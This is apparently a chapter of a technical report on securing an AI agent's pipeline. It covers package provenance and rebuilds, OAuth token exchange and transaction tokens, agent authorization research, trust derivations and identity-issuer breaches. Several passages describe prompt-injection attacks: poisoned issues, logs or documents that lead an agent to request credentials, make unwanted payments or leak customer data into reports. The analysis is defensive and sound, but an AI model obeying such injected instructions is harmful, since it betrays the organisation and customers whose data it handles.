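*Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry, had an attestation for their latest release. The study queried Crates.io (Rust), npm (JavaScript), PyPI (Python) and RubyGems (Ruby). For Crates.io, it counted the registry's own record of which workflow uploaded the package, which is weaker than a signed attestation.

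Santos-Grueiro found far higher figures, 43% of packages on npm and 40% on PyPI. The two results are compatible because Santos-Grueiro counted a package if any of its releases had provenance and included only packages with at least four releases since April 2024. The samples also favour projects that publish often, which tend to automate their releases. The lower figures are the better guide for the thousands of small packages that an agent may depend on indirectly. Neither study covers container images, so neither shows how often agents themselves have provenance.

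### Rebuilding as a second opinion

Provenance relies on the original build platform. Independent rebuilding avoids that by having someone else build the same source on separate machines and compare the resulting files. If an attacker tampered with the original build, the files should differ. A user can also install the rebuilder's copy to avoid the original pipeline.

To find out how often this works, Solarin and colleagues tried to rebuild the latest release of 34,005 packages. Their software located each package's source commit, worked out which build tools the project used and ran the registry's standard build commands. It counted a rebuild as a match if the files were identical, if they differed only in packaging details such as timestamps, or if the remaining differences were limited to a fixed list of files and fields that don't affect execution.

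The table shows the results for packages without provenance. The last column multiplies the other two.

| Registry | Rebuilds completed | Matches among completed rebuilds | Matches among all packages tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crates.io | 74.7% | 87.4% | about 65% |
| npm | 50.9% | 52.9% | about 27% |
| PyPI | 49.1% | 64.6% | about 32% |
| RubyGems | 70.9% | 79.4% | about 56% |

A more capable rebuilder might match more of these packages. But the study left out packages with no link to a public repository, and between 14.7% and 42.4% of each registry's packages lacked a valid link. The share of a whole registry that anyone can check this way may therefore be lower than the figures in the last column.

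Most failures had innocent causes, so a mismatch is a reason to investigate rather than evidence of an attack. The team examined 134 mismatched packages in detail and identified 185 causes. About 61% were different versions of build tools or dependencies, changes that the release workflow made to the source, or files that the workflow generated. In one case, the original build used version 3.2.3 of the tool Cython and the rebuild used 3.2.6, which produced different code.

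Packages with provenance did much better. On npm, 72.4% of rebuilds finished and 73.2% of those matched. To test whether the provenance itself helped, Solarin and colleagues rebuilt the same packages without using it. Using it raised the share of verified packages by at most 3.6 percentage points, and on RubyGems it lowered the share by 0.9 points. These packages seem to do better mostly because projects that publish provenance already have tidier builds.

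The study also found that the provenance can identify the wrong commit. Some release workflows change the source, commit the change and then publish. The provenance may then give the commit that started the workflow instead of the one that went into the package, so a reviewer who reads only the recorded commit could miss the last change.

Google's OSS Rebuild is a public service that rebuilds popular packages. In a comparison on 600 packages, Solarin and colleagues' software verified 55% and Google's verified 26%, while 39% could not be verified by either tool. Solarin and colleagues ran the comparison themselves and tested one version of Google's tool. On the npm packages it already supports, Google's tool did better, verifying 46% to their 39%, because it has build instructions written for individual packages.

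For its own image, example-org has a big advantage over these rebuilders because it already knows the source, tools and commands. It could build the image again on a second platform and compare the two before letting nightly-agent.yml use it. Pinning the exact versions of the build tools and packages would remove the most common cause of mismatches, and using few components with compiled native code would also help. The comparison would reveal interference with one of the two builds, but not a malicious package that both builds download or a harmful change already merged into main.

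## Passing the pipeline's identity along when the agent calls other services

When the nightly agent saves its report, the storage service receives an access token for a service account. The credential issuer checked the repository, branch and workflow before it granted that token, but the token usually identifies only the account to the storage service. The storage log therefore shows which account wrote a file and when, but not that nightly-agent.yml was running, which run it was or who last changed the schedule. An administrator who later finds a strange file in the bucket has to compare the time it was written with the logs of the credential issuer and GitHub. If two workflows share the account, the administrator may still be unable to tell which one wrote the file.

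Each additional service in the chain hides more about where a request came from. Suppose example-org adds a formatter that turns the agent's draft into a finished report, and an archive that writes these reports to cloud storage. The archive then writes every file under its own account, whichever program requested it, and can identify only the formatter as its caller.

### Why forwarding the access token is a poor fix

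The agent could send its own access token to the formatter, which could forward it to the archive. The archive would then see the agent's account, but it couldn't tell whether the agent or the formatter had made the request, because both would present the same token.

Forwarding the token also gives the formatter every permission the agent has, including access to customers' issues. The token's audience would have to include all the services, which removes the protection of separate audiences. Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, warn that an attacker who extracts a forwarded access token can replay it at any service that accepts it, possibly long after the original request has finished.

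### Impersonation and delegation

Token exchange avoids this. The formatter trades the token it received for a new one that works only at the archive. In one example from RFC 8693 (Jones et al.), the new token is for a single backend service and lasts one minute.

The new token can use either impersonation or delegation. With impersonation, it names only a subject, the party on whose behalf the request is made, so the archive can't distinguish the formatter from that subject. With delegation, it also names an actor, the party using the token. This actor is unrelated to GitHub's `actor` claim.

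If the workflow is the subject, the agent's token for the formatter would contain these fields under delegation:

```
"aud": "https://formatter.example.org",
"sub": "repo:example-org/reports:ref:refs/heads/main",
"act": { "sub": "spiffe://example.org/nightly-agent" }
```

The formatter's token for the archive would add one layer:

```
"aud": "https://archive.example.org",
"sub": "repo:example-org/reports:ref:refs/heads/main",
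"act": {
  "sub": "spiffe://example.org/formatter",
  "act": { "sub": "spiffe://example.org/nightly-agent" }
}
```

The outer `act` holds the current actor and the inner `act` holds the previous one. Under impersonation, the second token would have the same `aud` and `sub` but no `act`.

To get the second token, the formatter sends example-org's authorization server the token it received, as `subject_token`, and a token that proves its own identity, as `actor_token`. Without an actor token, the server can only issue an impersonation token. The server should also authenticate whoever requests an exchange, because otherwise a thief could exchange one stolen token for several others. The optional `may_act` claim names a party that may act for the subject. If the claim in the agent's token names the formatter, the server can refuse an exchange by any other service.

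Some details of RFC 8693 are easy to miss:

- **Earlier actors are only history.** The archive may base its decision on the top-level claims and the current actor, but not on the inner `act`. It can log that the nightly agent was involved, but it can't use that field to treat requests from AI agents more strictly.
- **Permissions multiply.** If the agent requests one token with the scopes "read" and "write" for both the issue tracker and the archive, it is asking for both rights at both services. An agent that only reads issues and writes reports should request two tokens.
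- **The new token stands alone.** Revoking the agent's token doesn't automatically revoke the one the formatter got in exchange.

The standard also lets each authorization server decide whether to name an actor. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard has no common rules for extending or validating a chain over several exchanges. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds a similar gap between token types. Two companies that support RFC 8693 may therefore be unable to interpret each other's chains.

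### One token for the whole transaction

Transaction tokens work differently. A single token describes the original request, and every service passes it on unchanged. Tulshibagwale and colleagues' draft requires each trust domain to have one logical service that issues these tokens. It explicitly covers work that starts on a timer, so the nightly agent could request a token at the start of its call to the formatter:

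| Field | Content for the nightly agent |
|---|---|
| `txn` | A unique ID for this transaction |
| `sub` | The workflow on whose behalf the agent works |
| `req_wl` | The nightly agent, as the workload that requested the token |
| `scope` | Saving one report |
| `tctx` | Details that must stay fixed, such as the GitHub run number and the report's destination |
| `rctx` | Circumstances of the request, such as the network address |
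| `aud`, `exp` | Example-org's trust domain; an expiry time a few minutes away |

The formatter can't redirect the report to another folder by editing `tctx`, because the signature would no longer match. A service can request a replacement token, but the replacement must not permit more than the original.

A transaction token doesn't identify the service that presents it, so services have to authenticate each other separately. The archive can therefore identify both the workload that started the transaction and the service calling it now. In a longer chain, it couldn't identify the services in between, which nested `act` fields can record.

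Anyone who copies a transaction token can replay it until it expires. A service can store each `txn` value and reject repeats, but if it runs as several instances, they all need to share the stored values.

The token is also valid only within example-org's trust domain, so the cloud's storage service won't accept it. For calls to another domain, the draft recommends a companion specification, *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*, which the other domain must also support. Until it does, the archive could save the transaction ID alongside each report, which would let an administrator trace a file in the bucket to a GitHub run. The archive shouldn't log the whole token, because someone who read the log could replay it.

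### Which proposals are finished

The IETF publishes documents at very different stages, and they look much alike. Anyone can submit an individual draft. A working-group draft has the backing of a group of participants but may still change. Either kind expires after six months unless its authors renew it.

The IETF's WIMSE working group deals with how services prove their identity to each other. In June 2026 its page, *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (wimse)*, listed seven active drafts, including an overall architecture, a format for workload identifiers and ways to authenticate over encrypted connections or with signed web requests. The draft on credentials requires a workload to prove that it holds a private key, so a thief who copied only the formatter's credential couldn't use it. This would complement transaction tokens, which need a separate way to identify the caller.

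Individual drafts deal more directly with agents. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adds one field for the agent and another for the person or system that started it. An autonomous agent may omit the second field, so it might be missing for the nightly agent, where an administrator would most want to know who or what started it. AIMS combines WIMSE, SPIFFE and OAuth into one model for agents, according to *AIP* (Prakash, 2026). AIMS doesn't define a new token that example-org could use.

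The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which agents use to find and call tools, is specified outside the IETF. Prakash explains that MCP's optional authorization uses OAuth 2.1 to authenticate a client to a tool server. If the nightly agent asked a second agent to call the tool, the server would authenticate only the second agent and receive no record of the first. Prakash also cites a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic, which examined about 2,000 MCP servers and found that none had authentication.

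| Document | Kind | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693) | Adopted standard | Published in 2020 |
| Identity chaining across domains | Working-group draft | Approved and awaiting publication in June 2026 |
| Transaction tokens | Working-group draft | Group consensus reached by August 2026; submission for approval planned for December |
| WIMSE drafts | Working-group drafts | In progress in July 2026 |
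| AIMS | Individual draft | First version in early 2026 |
| Transaction tokens for agents | Individual draft | May 2026 version due to expire on November 23 |
| OAuth actor profile | Individual draft | April 2026 version due to expire on November 1 |
| Verifiable actor chains | Individual draft | June 2026 version due to expire on December 17 |
| MCP authorization | Part of MCP's own specification | In the specification, but optional |

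*OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026), itself an individual draft, reports that identity chaining has been approved. If example-org needs a system that works now, it can build on RFC 8693 and add its own rules for the actor fields. Transaction tokens are close enough to completion for a trial inside one organisation, where a late format change would affect only that organisation's services.

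### Three research designs

Researchers have gone further than the standards. Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) makes delegation verifiable across several agent protocols. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) moves the decision about each tool call to a separate machine. *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) signs every call between an agent and its tools, models and data.

| | AIP | aiAuthZ | Authenticated Workflows |
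|---|---|---|---|
| What is signed | Each delegation and its limits | Each message from a user | Each call's arguments and policy reference, and each result |
| Signing key | The delegating party's private key | A secret shared by the user and the gateway | The private key of the caller, or of the service for a result |
| Who checks | The server that receives the call | A gateway away from the agent's host | A checkpoint at each tool, model or data source |
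| Where the policy is | Inside the token | On the gateway | In a central store that the checkpoints consult |

In AIP's chained format, each party adds a signed block to the token and can only narrow the permissions it received. If example-org let the nightly agent use the formatter and the archive, the agent could, without contacting an authorization server, add a block that lets the formatter use only the archive. Ordinary token exchange can also record the chain in nested `act` fields, so Prakash overstates the difference by arguing that it leaves no record. AIP's advantage is that each delegating party signs its own step, so the archive doesn't have to rely on a central server's record of the chain.

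Prakash made 600 attack attempts of six kinds, including forged tokens and attempts to use a tool outside the granted scope. AIP rejected all of them, while checks on ordinary signed JWTs rejected 400. The other 200 were delegations beyond the permitted depth and delegations with an empty purpose field. Ordinary JWTs have no rules about either, so those 200 rejections show that AIP enforces its own rules, not that it prevents more harm. The purpose field only has to contain some text, which a compromised agent can supply. AIP added about 2.4 milliseconds to tasks that averaged 2.7 seconds, but Prakash measured only ten runs, on one machine.

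AIP doesn't address misuse within the granted scope or replay before a token expires, and it relies on short lifetimes instead of a working revocation system. Its budgets limit each token separately and don't track total spending. An agent with a one-dollar limit could give five helpers tokens with one-dollar limits, and every token would pass the check.

Kodathala's **aiAuthZ** gateway links each tool call to the last signed message in the session. It then checks the sender's role, the call's arguments (such as file paths and recipients) and how often the sender has used the tool. The agent cannot read or change the rules for these checks. A nightly run has no human message, so a system identity would have to sign a message instead. Its signing key would be the kind of stored secret that federation removes from the pipeline, so example-org would need to keep it away from the agent's job.

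Kodathala tested 15 language models on eight attack scenarios, with five runs of each. Among the 14 models that completed all eight, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, counting a scenario as refused only if the model resisted in every run. With the gateway in place, no dangerous call reached a tool, but Kodathala acknowledges that this follows from the set-up, because the policy barred the caller's role from those tools. The variation between models is the useful finding. In a separate test, one model refused a malicious instruction in a log of about 500 tokens (word fragments) but followed it in logs of 4,000 tokens or more. An agent that reads a long backlog of issues could have the same weakness, while the gateway's rules don't depend on text length.

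The gateway can't stop calls that bypass it, so the team has to disable any built-in tools that do the same work. It also fails if an attacker controls its host. Because the gateway holds a copy of every signing secret, its records can't prove to an outsider that a user sent a message.

In **Authenticated Workflows**, the caller signs the arguments together with a reference to the policy, so changing either invalidates the signature. The receiving checkpoint allows only what both the caller's policy and the resource's policy permit. A policy can also require signed proof of an earlier step. For example, the archive could refuse any report without a signed statement that another service had removed customers' names.

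Rajagopalan and Rao report that the system blocked every attack in 174 test cases and raised no false alarms. The cases repeat 18 variants of 11 attack patterns across different agent frameworks, so there are fewer distinct attacks than test cases. The system also blocked emulations of two real incidents. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, the company behind the system, and the pair chose both the attacks and the policies. Perfect results under those conditions show that the checks work as designed, but they are weak evidence of how often a customer's own policy would miss an attack or block legitimate work.

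They leave each organisation to write the policy, and don't try to judge whether an application's behaviour is safe. Their guarantees also assume that the checkpoints and central services are intact.

### When a valid chain carries a bad request

A signed chain, like a single identity token, doesn't show that anyone wanted the request. If a malicious issue misleads the nightly agent, the formatter still adds itself correctly as an actor, and the chain still passes the archive's checks. Prakash treats preventing such misuse as outside the token's purpose.

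Kodathala, like Rajagopalan and Rao, replies that a service can check each call against a policy, whatever led the model to make it. In Rajagopalan and Rao's example, a poisoned document causes a model to request a file of credentials. The request has a valid signature, but the tool rejects it because the policy forbids access to that file path. Kodathala aims to prevent a deceived model "from acting beyond the verified user's authority".

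This works well when the harmful call differs from the agent's normal calls. The nightly agent has a narrow task, so its policy can allow only one report a night, in one folder, below a certain size, and no email. A misled agent then can't send customer data to an outside address. It can still write a false report, because that report can have the same name, size and destination as an accurate one.

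In Kodathala's test on the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, the gateway blocked all seven calls that the attacker wanted and the models attempted. A list of approved payees stopped them. Identity played no part, because the injected instructions ran under the legitimate user's own identity, as they would in the nightly agent. The list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed fell from 100% to 80%. Neither model completed an attack without the gateway either, so the policy had no measured benefit in this test.

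Calls that are harmless individually can also cause harm in combination. The nightly agent is allowed to read private issues and to write a report that many employees can open, so a misled agent could copy one customer's details into the report without exceeding its permissions. Requiring signed proof that another service had removed those details would help, as long as that service is an ordinary program that doesn't take instructions from the text it processes.

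## Finding which parties the proof depends on

A signed statement is only as trustworthy as the party that signed it, so an administrator judging the nightly agent's access needs a list of those parties. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) introduces a small logic that helps to compile the list.

### "Says" and "speaks for"

The logic deals with principals. A principal is anything that can be the source of a request, such as a person, a machine, a role or a signing key. Two terms connect them:

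- **Says.** "A says s" means that we may proceed as though A had made the statement s. If a signature matches a public key, that key says whatever the signed text contains.
- **Speaks for.** "A speaks for B" means that whenever A says something, we may believe that B says it too. A company's signing key speaks for the company.

The proof relies mainly on the handoff rule. If A speaks for B, and A says that C speaks for B, then C speaks for B. An administrator who controls a service account can therefore let a workflow use it.

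### Why the credential issuer accepts the request

Suppose nightly-agent.yml sends Anthropic a request for access to its models. In the derivation below, "the sender" is whoever sent the request, "the workflow" is nightly-agent.yml on main, and "the account" is the service account in the federation rule.

| Line | Statement | Why Anthropic accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GitHub's key speaks for GitHub. | **Assumed.** Anthropic gets the public key from GitHub's address, but can't tell who has the private key. |
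| 2 | GitHub's key says that the sender speaks for the workflow. | **Checked.** The token's signature, issuer, audience and times are valid, and nobody has exchanged it before. |
| 3 | GitHub says that the sender speaks for the workflow. | Follows from 1 and 2. |
| 4 | GitHub speaks for the workflow. | **Assumed.** The administrator accepted this by registering GitHub as an issuer. |
| 5 | The sender speaks for the workflow. | Follows from 3 and 4 by the handoff rule. |
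| 6 | The administrator says that the workflow speaks for the account. | **Checked.** The federation rule says so, and the token's claims match it. |
| 7 | The administrator speaks for the account. | **Partly checked.** Only an administrator's login can create the rule, but Anthropic assumes the right person was using it. |
| 8 | The workflow speaks for the account. | Follows from 6 and 7 by the handoff rule. |
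| 9 | The sender speaks for the account. | Follows from 5 and 8. |
| 10 | The sender says, "Issue an access token for the account." | **Checked.** Anthropic received this request. |
| 11 | The account says, "Issue an access token for the account." | Follows from 9 and 10. |

Anthropic then issues the token, within the limits of the rule and the account's role.

Assuming that GitHub speaks for the workflow also means trusting GitHub not to impersonate it. Lampson and colleagues point out that an authority trusted to vouch for someone can also impersonate them by vouching for a channel it controls. GitHub, or anyone with its signing key, could therefore get the nightly agent's credential without running nightly-agent.yml.

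The statement about the sender has a different weakness, because GitHub's token doesn't name a key or connection that belongs to the job. In effect, anyone who presents the token is accepted as the job. Lampson and colleagues warned against statements of this form in 1992, because someone can copy the message to another channel. A credential tied to a private key avoids this problem.

They also make a conclusion expire as soon as any of its premises does. OpenAI's API follows this principle. Anthropic relaxes it, so the agent can rely on a GitHub statement for up to five minutes after it expires.

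Anthropic's confidence in GitHub's public key comes from the encrypted connection to GitHub's address. Google Cloud's *Best practices for using Workload Identity Federation* explains that if an organisation runs its own issuer and a load balancer handles the encryption, the connection proves only the load balancer's identity. Someone who controlled the load balancer could substitute their own public keys and then sign tokens that Google would accept. If example-org uploads its SPIRE Server's keys by hand instead, it relies on whoever uploads them, rather than on the load balancer, to provide the right keys.

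### Tracing the remaining premises

The same method works for other requests:

1. Write down the last statement the service needs before it grants the request.
2. Ask whose word supports that statement and why the service believes them.
3. Repeat the question until you reach a statement that nobody else vouches for. Record it as a premise.
4. Note which premises the service checks and which it assumes.
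5. For each premise, ask what would follow if it were false and who could notice.

The list should include only components whose misbehaviour could give someone access they shouldn't have. Lampson and colleagues reserve the term trusted computing base for these components. If the network loses the identity token, the agent can't work that night, but nobody gains improper access, so the network doesn't belong on the list.

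The derivation is enough for Anthropic, which only has to decide whether the workflow may use the account. Example-org also needs to know that the workflow will do what its authors intended. This depends on the machine, the code and the agent's image, so the table adds premises about all three.

| Premise | What someone checks | What follows if it is false | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only GitHub can use its signing key | Anthropic checks the signature, but not who made it | Someone else can sign a valid token for any workflow on GitHub | GitHub, or example-org if it finds an exchange with no matching run |
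| GitHub's record of which run is which is correct | Nothing at the exchange | A genuine token describes the wrong job | GitHub, or example-org by comparing exchanges with runs |
| The runner's operator runs the job faithfully and doesn't copy its tokens | The rule can require a GitHub-hosted runner, but not an honest one | The operator can use the agent's access or change what the job does | Mostly the operator |
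| Everyone who can change the workflow or its dependencies acts in example-org's interest | Reviewers may check changes to the workflow, but few teams review every dependency | The token is true but the code is harmful, so the run is a compromised caller | Reviewers, a dependency's maintainers or outside researchers |
| The administrator of the federation rules wrote the rule that example-org wants | Anthropic checks the administrator's role | Another workflow gets access, or nightly-agent.yml gets too much | Another administrator who reads the rules |
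| The builder made the agent's image from the stated source | The cluster can check the provenance, but Anthropic doesn't | The image contains code that isn't in the source, and its provenance is still valid | Someone who rebuilds the image independently |
| Anthropic carries out its checks correctly | Customers can test some of them from outside | Anthropic accepts a token it should refuse | Anthropic or an outside researcher |

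Some arrangements need more rows. If the rule identifies example-org only by name, the proof also depends on nobody else having taken over the name. If the agent runs in a trusted execution environment, the proof also depends on the processor's manufacturer.

Comparing exchanges with runs requires a record of both. Anthropic keeps an authentication history, but Google Cloud customers must enable data access logs for the token service to be sure every exchange is recorded.

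The rows also aren't independent. If example-org uses GitHub-hosted runners for both the nightly job and the build, GitHub is responsible for the signing key, the record of runs, the runner and the builder. An intruder with enough control over GitHub could make all four premises false at once.

Provenance might not expose such an intruder, because Sigstore accepts a valid token from a trusted provider as sufficient proof of identity, according to its *Security model*. Verifiers must reject certificates that aren't in Sigstore's public log, but this exposes a forger only if example-org monitors the log for its own name, as Sigstore's *Threat Model* recommends.

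Requiring a second party's agreement would reduce this dependence. In the logic of Lampson and colleagues, two principals can form a joint principal that makes a statement only if both make it. *DiVerify* (2024) similarly requires a threshold of identity checks before someone can sign software, and its prototype on Sigstore added little overhead. A federation rule at Anthropic names a single issuer, so example-org can't require two issuers to agree there.

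### Who can change the rules

Whoever can edit a federation rule decides which workflows can act as the account. Google Cloud gives a similar warning about attribute mappings, which translate claims in an outside token into Google's own terms. Changing a mapping may give different workflows access even though nobody has edited the account's permissions. Google recommends keeping these settings in a dedicated project with few administrators and preventing other projects from creating their own. In an ordinary project, anyone with the Owner role can change them.

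Some organisations prefer to change their rules through a pipeline, so they can keep the rules in a repository and review each change. Anthropic's *Manage WIF with the Admin API* explains how to set this up. An administrator uses the console to create one rule with the scope `org:admin` for a trusted workflow. The workflow can then register issuers and manage the rules that give other workflows ordinary access within a workspace, including the nightly agent's rule.

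Suppose example-org calls this workflow manage-access.yml and keeps it in a repository named infrastructure. The administrator has given it control over which workflows can use the nightly agent's account. The agent's access now also depends on everyone who can change manage-access.yml or its dependencies, and on the operator of its runner. An auditor who read only the nightly agent's rule would miss all these parties.

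Anthropic limits this authority in several ways:

- A person has to create the first `org:admin` rule in the console. Anthropic calls this "a deliberate human action", and a workflow can't do it for itself.
- The workflow can create or change only rules with the scopes `workspace:developer` and `workspace:inference`. It therefore can't write a rule that gives another workflow administrative access.
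- It can't update an issuer that supports a rule with any other scope. GitHub supports the workflow's own `org:admin` rule, so manage-access.yml can't change where Anthropic gets GitHub's keys.

The token for the manage-access.yml workflow still gives full access, with some exceptions, to Anthropic's administrative interface, which covers members, invitations, workspaces and API keys. The rule for this workflow should therefore be the strictest in the organisation, and changes to it should get at least as much review as changes to nightly-agent.yml.

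Anthropic doesn't accept stored administrative keys for managing federation, but OpenAI's beta for Codex requires one. According to OpenAI's *Admin API*, the key's owner must be an active administrator. A team that automates federation changes therefore still has to protect a stored key, even though federation removes stored keys elsewhere.

Tracing one request also shows only one way to reach the account. At Anthropic, several rules can lead to the same service account, and the account can have its own key. Google Cloud warns that registering the same issuer twice can give one workflow two identities, so an administrator who revokes one might not realise that the other still works. The administrator should therefore list every rule and key that leads to the nightly agent's account and trace each one.

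### When an identity issuer fails

In May and June 2023, a hacking group known as Storm-0558 forged tokens with a Microsoft signing key from 2016 and used them to break into the Microsoft email accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), an official US inquiry, links the group to China. The group's victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China, and it downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

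Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced the keys for consumer accounts by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the process caused a major outage. No automatic alert warned the responsible teams that an old key was still active.

The stolen key should have worked only for consumer accounts. Microsoft's mail system also accepted it for business accounts, because its developers assumed a software library checked which kind of account a key was valid for. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the library checked only the signature. In the terms of Lampson and colleagues, the key spoke for consumer accounts, but the mail system treated it as speaking for business accounts too. Two premises failed, because the key was no longer secret and the mail system didn't fully check the tokens it received.

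The State Department, a Microsoft customer, detected unusual activity on June 15, before Microsoft did. The next day, an alert the department had written pointed to the same problem. The alert used a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. Most of the other victims couldn't have found the intrusion themselves, and only Microsoft could identify them.

Nobody has established how the group got the key. In September 2023 Microsoft said the group had most probably found it in a crash dump, a copy of a failed program's memory. In March 2024 Microsoft added a correction saying it had found no crash dump containing the key. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and criticised Microsoft for taking months to correct a statement it knew to be inaccurate.

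In *One Token to rule them all*, the security researcher Mollema describes a flaw in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service for organisations. The flaw, disclosed in September 2025, didn't involve a stolen key. Microsoft's own services used a special kind of token to act on behalf of users, and an older Entra interface accepted these tokens without properly checking which customer organisation they came from. Mollema found that a token from his own test organisation could give him administrator access to almost any other. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the flaw's entry in a public register of software vulnerabilities, rates it critical, with the maximum score of 10.

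Mollema reported the flaw on July 14, 2025, and Microsoft fixed it three days later. Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its records. Customers couldn't confirm this, because reading data through this interface left no trace in their logs, although changing data usually did. Microsoft said in a notice quoted by SecurityWeek that the flaw "requires no customer action to resolve". Customers had no setting that would have prevented abuse of the flaw.

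A comparable failure at GitHub would defeat even a precise federation rule, because a forged token can contain whatever claims the rule requires. Example-org's remaining protection would be the limits on the service account, such as a storage role that can only add files.

### Whether moving trust is a gain

In federation, the handoff rule can only pass on authority that someone already has, so every derivation starts with a party that the service trusts without further proof. Anthropic tells customers that federation can't be stronger than the outside identity provider whose signatures it relies on. A carelessly written federation rule or a compromised runner can make it weaker than that provider.

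SLSA makes a similar argument about builds. At build level 2, users have to trust each developer who can influence the pipeline. GitHub's way of reaching level 3 transfers that trust to whoever controls the shared workflow. SLSA still describes the change as worthwhile because it leaves fewer places to attack.

When its pipeline on GitHub used a stored key, example-org already relied on GitHub to keep the key and deliver it to the runner. It also relied on the runner's operator and on everyone who could change the workflow. Federation keeps those dependencies and adds GitHub's signing key and record of runs. It also means example-org no longer has to worry about copies of the permanent key, including ones it doesn't know about.

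How much this helps depends on the new holder. GitHub can protect its signing key better than most teams protect one in a pipeline. The Microsoft case is a reason not to assume that it does, because Microsoft described its own production environment as highly isolated.

Better records are a more dependable gain. When each workload has its own service account, an administrator can see which workload made a request, something a shared key can't show.

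The strongest argument for federation is that the pipeline stores no permanent secret. The stolen SpotBugs token still worked 95 days after its theft, whereas a stolen GitHub identity token expires in about five minutes, whether or not the team notices the theft. But the issuer still has a long-lived secret, its signing key, and Microsoft's was about seven years old when Storm-0558 used it.

Federation also concentrates risk in the issuer. Someone who steals an issuer's signing key may be able to reach every organisation that trusts the issuer, whereas example-org's stored key gives a thief access to only one organisation's account. Federation is still a good choice for most teams, because leaked keys are very common and few thefts of issuers' signing keys have been documented. The benefit is less clear for an organisation that a group like Storm-0558 might target.

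Segat argues that existing identity systems have a single point of compromise because they rely on central or manual coordination, and he proposes a ledger shared by several organisations. He also considers it a limitation that administrators must register each outside issuer individually. This is an obstacle for agents that need to deal with unfamiliar companies at short notice, but it is useful for the nightly agent because example-org can read the whole list of issuers it trusts and remove any it doesn't need.

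Federation doesn't limit who can change or start the workflow. PyPI's *Security model* describes PyPI's version of federation as more secure than a password or long-lived token, but "not a substitute" for limiting who can trigger a project's publishing workflows. If a stranger can get code into nightly-agent.yml's job, GitHub will still sign a true statement about that job, and Anthropic will accept it.

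## When an approved workflow has been taken over

A federation rule can admit only nightly-agent.yml on main. But however the rule is worded, it can't refuse that workflow when somebody else controls what the job does.

### Why the issuer treats both runs alike

Model providers, clouds and package registries usually act as automatic issuers when they exchange identity tokens. An automatic issuer grants every request whose claims match a rule and applies no further judgement. Two premises are enough for the argument:

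1. The issuer's decision depends only on the token's claims and the rule, so two requests with the same claims get the same answer.
2. A compromised run can carry the same claims as an honest one.

The issuer must therefore accept both runs or refuse both, because any condition that blocks the compromised run also blocks the legitimate one. Refusing both would stop the report that example-org needs every night.

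The issuer also checks the token's signature, its expiry time and whether it has been used before, but these checks don't detect the takeover because GitHub issued the token moments ago to the job it describes.

No two tokens are identical, so the second premise depends on whether any difference between them reveals the takeover. A rule can catch an edited workflow file through `workflow_sha`, or an outsider's pull request through `event_name`. The premise holds when the attacker gets in through something that no claim describes, such as a package the job downloads or the text of a customer's issue.

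The argument covers the issuer's decision and not the damage that follows, which still depends on how much access the rule grants.

### What would break the argument

The first premise fails if the issuer's decision depends on another input. This helps only if a compromised run can't supply that input, and it can supply several of the obvious candidates.

| Further input | Could a nightly run misled by an issue supply it? |
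|---|---|
| A statement of purpose written by the agent | Yes, by repeating what it writes on an honest night |
| A second identity token from GitHub | Yes, because the job can request another |
| A new measurement of the agent's software | Yes, because the issue didn't change the program |
| A reviewer's approval before the job starts | Yes, because the reviewer decides before the agent reads anything |
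| A person's approval of the finished report | Only by deceiving that person |
| A signed result from a separate program that checked the report | Only by getting a bad report past the program's checks |

The last two inputs come from outside the job, after the agent has done its work. They require somebody to read the report every night or write a program that can recognise a bad one. The agent also can't hold the storage credential while it writes the report, because it could then save the file without waiting for approval.

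### The TanStack release of May 11, 2026

TanStack is a family of open-source libraries for building web applications. Its release workflow publishes them to npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The workflow authenticates through the same kind of federation that PyPI offers, so the pipeline stores no npm token.

On May 11, 2026, an attacker used this arrangement to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, two per package, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC. The security advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), rates the incident's severity 9.6 out of 10 and reports that the attacker published through TanStack's legitimate federation settings without modifying the publishing workflow.

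Tanner Linsley of TanStack wrote the project's own account the same day, and traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces it in full. A maintainer merged two ordinary changes into main, which started the release workflow at 19:15 and again at 19:16. The tests failed in both runs, so GitHub skipped the step that normally publishes the packages. But the attacker's code was already running inside the job, and it used the job's permission to obtain an identity token and publish the packages itself.

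Every relevant claim in that token was true. The repository was TanStack/router, the workflow was release.yml and the branch was main. A rule that named both the branch and the workflow file, like the strict one for the nightly agent, would have admitted both runs. A required reviewer probably wouldn't have stopped them either, because the reviewer would have seen only a maintainer's routine merge.

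TanStack's postmortem traces the publications to the two runs on main, and SLSA found the same workflow and branch in the packages' provenance. A federation rule limited to that workflow and branch would therefore have admitted the runs too. Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud compromises the TanStack ecosystem* instead blames a rule that trusted the whole repository, and describes a run triggered by a stray commit that a narrower rule could have refused. The rest of the public record doesn't support this account.

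Three assumptions had to fail together:

- **Read-only permissions would contain outsiders' code.** TanStack ran code from proposed changes in a workflow that measured package sizes. The author had tried to keep that job untrusted by limiting its permissions, but the limits didn't apply to GitHub's build cache, where jobs save files for later runs.
- **Cached files came from trusted runs.** The size-measuring workflow and the release workflow shared a cache, so files from an outsider's run could reach a release.
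- **Only the publishing step would use the job's right to an identity token.** GitHub grants that right to the whole job, so any code running in the job could use it.

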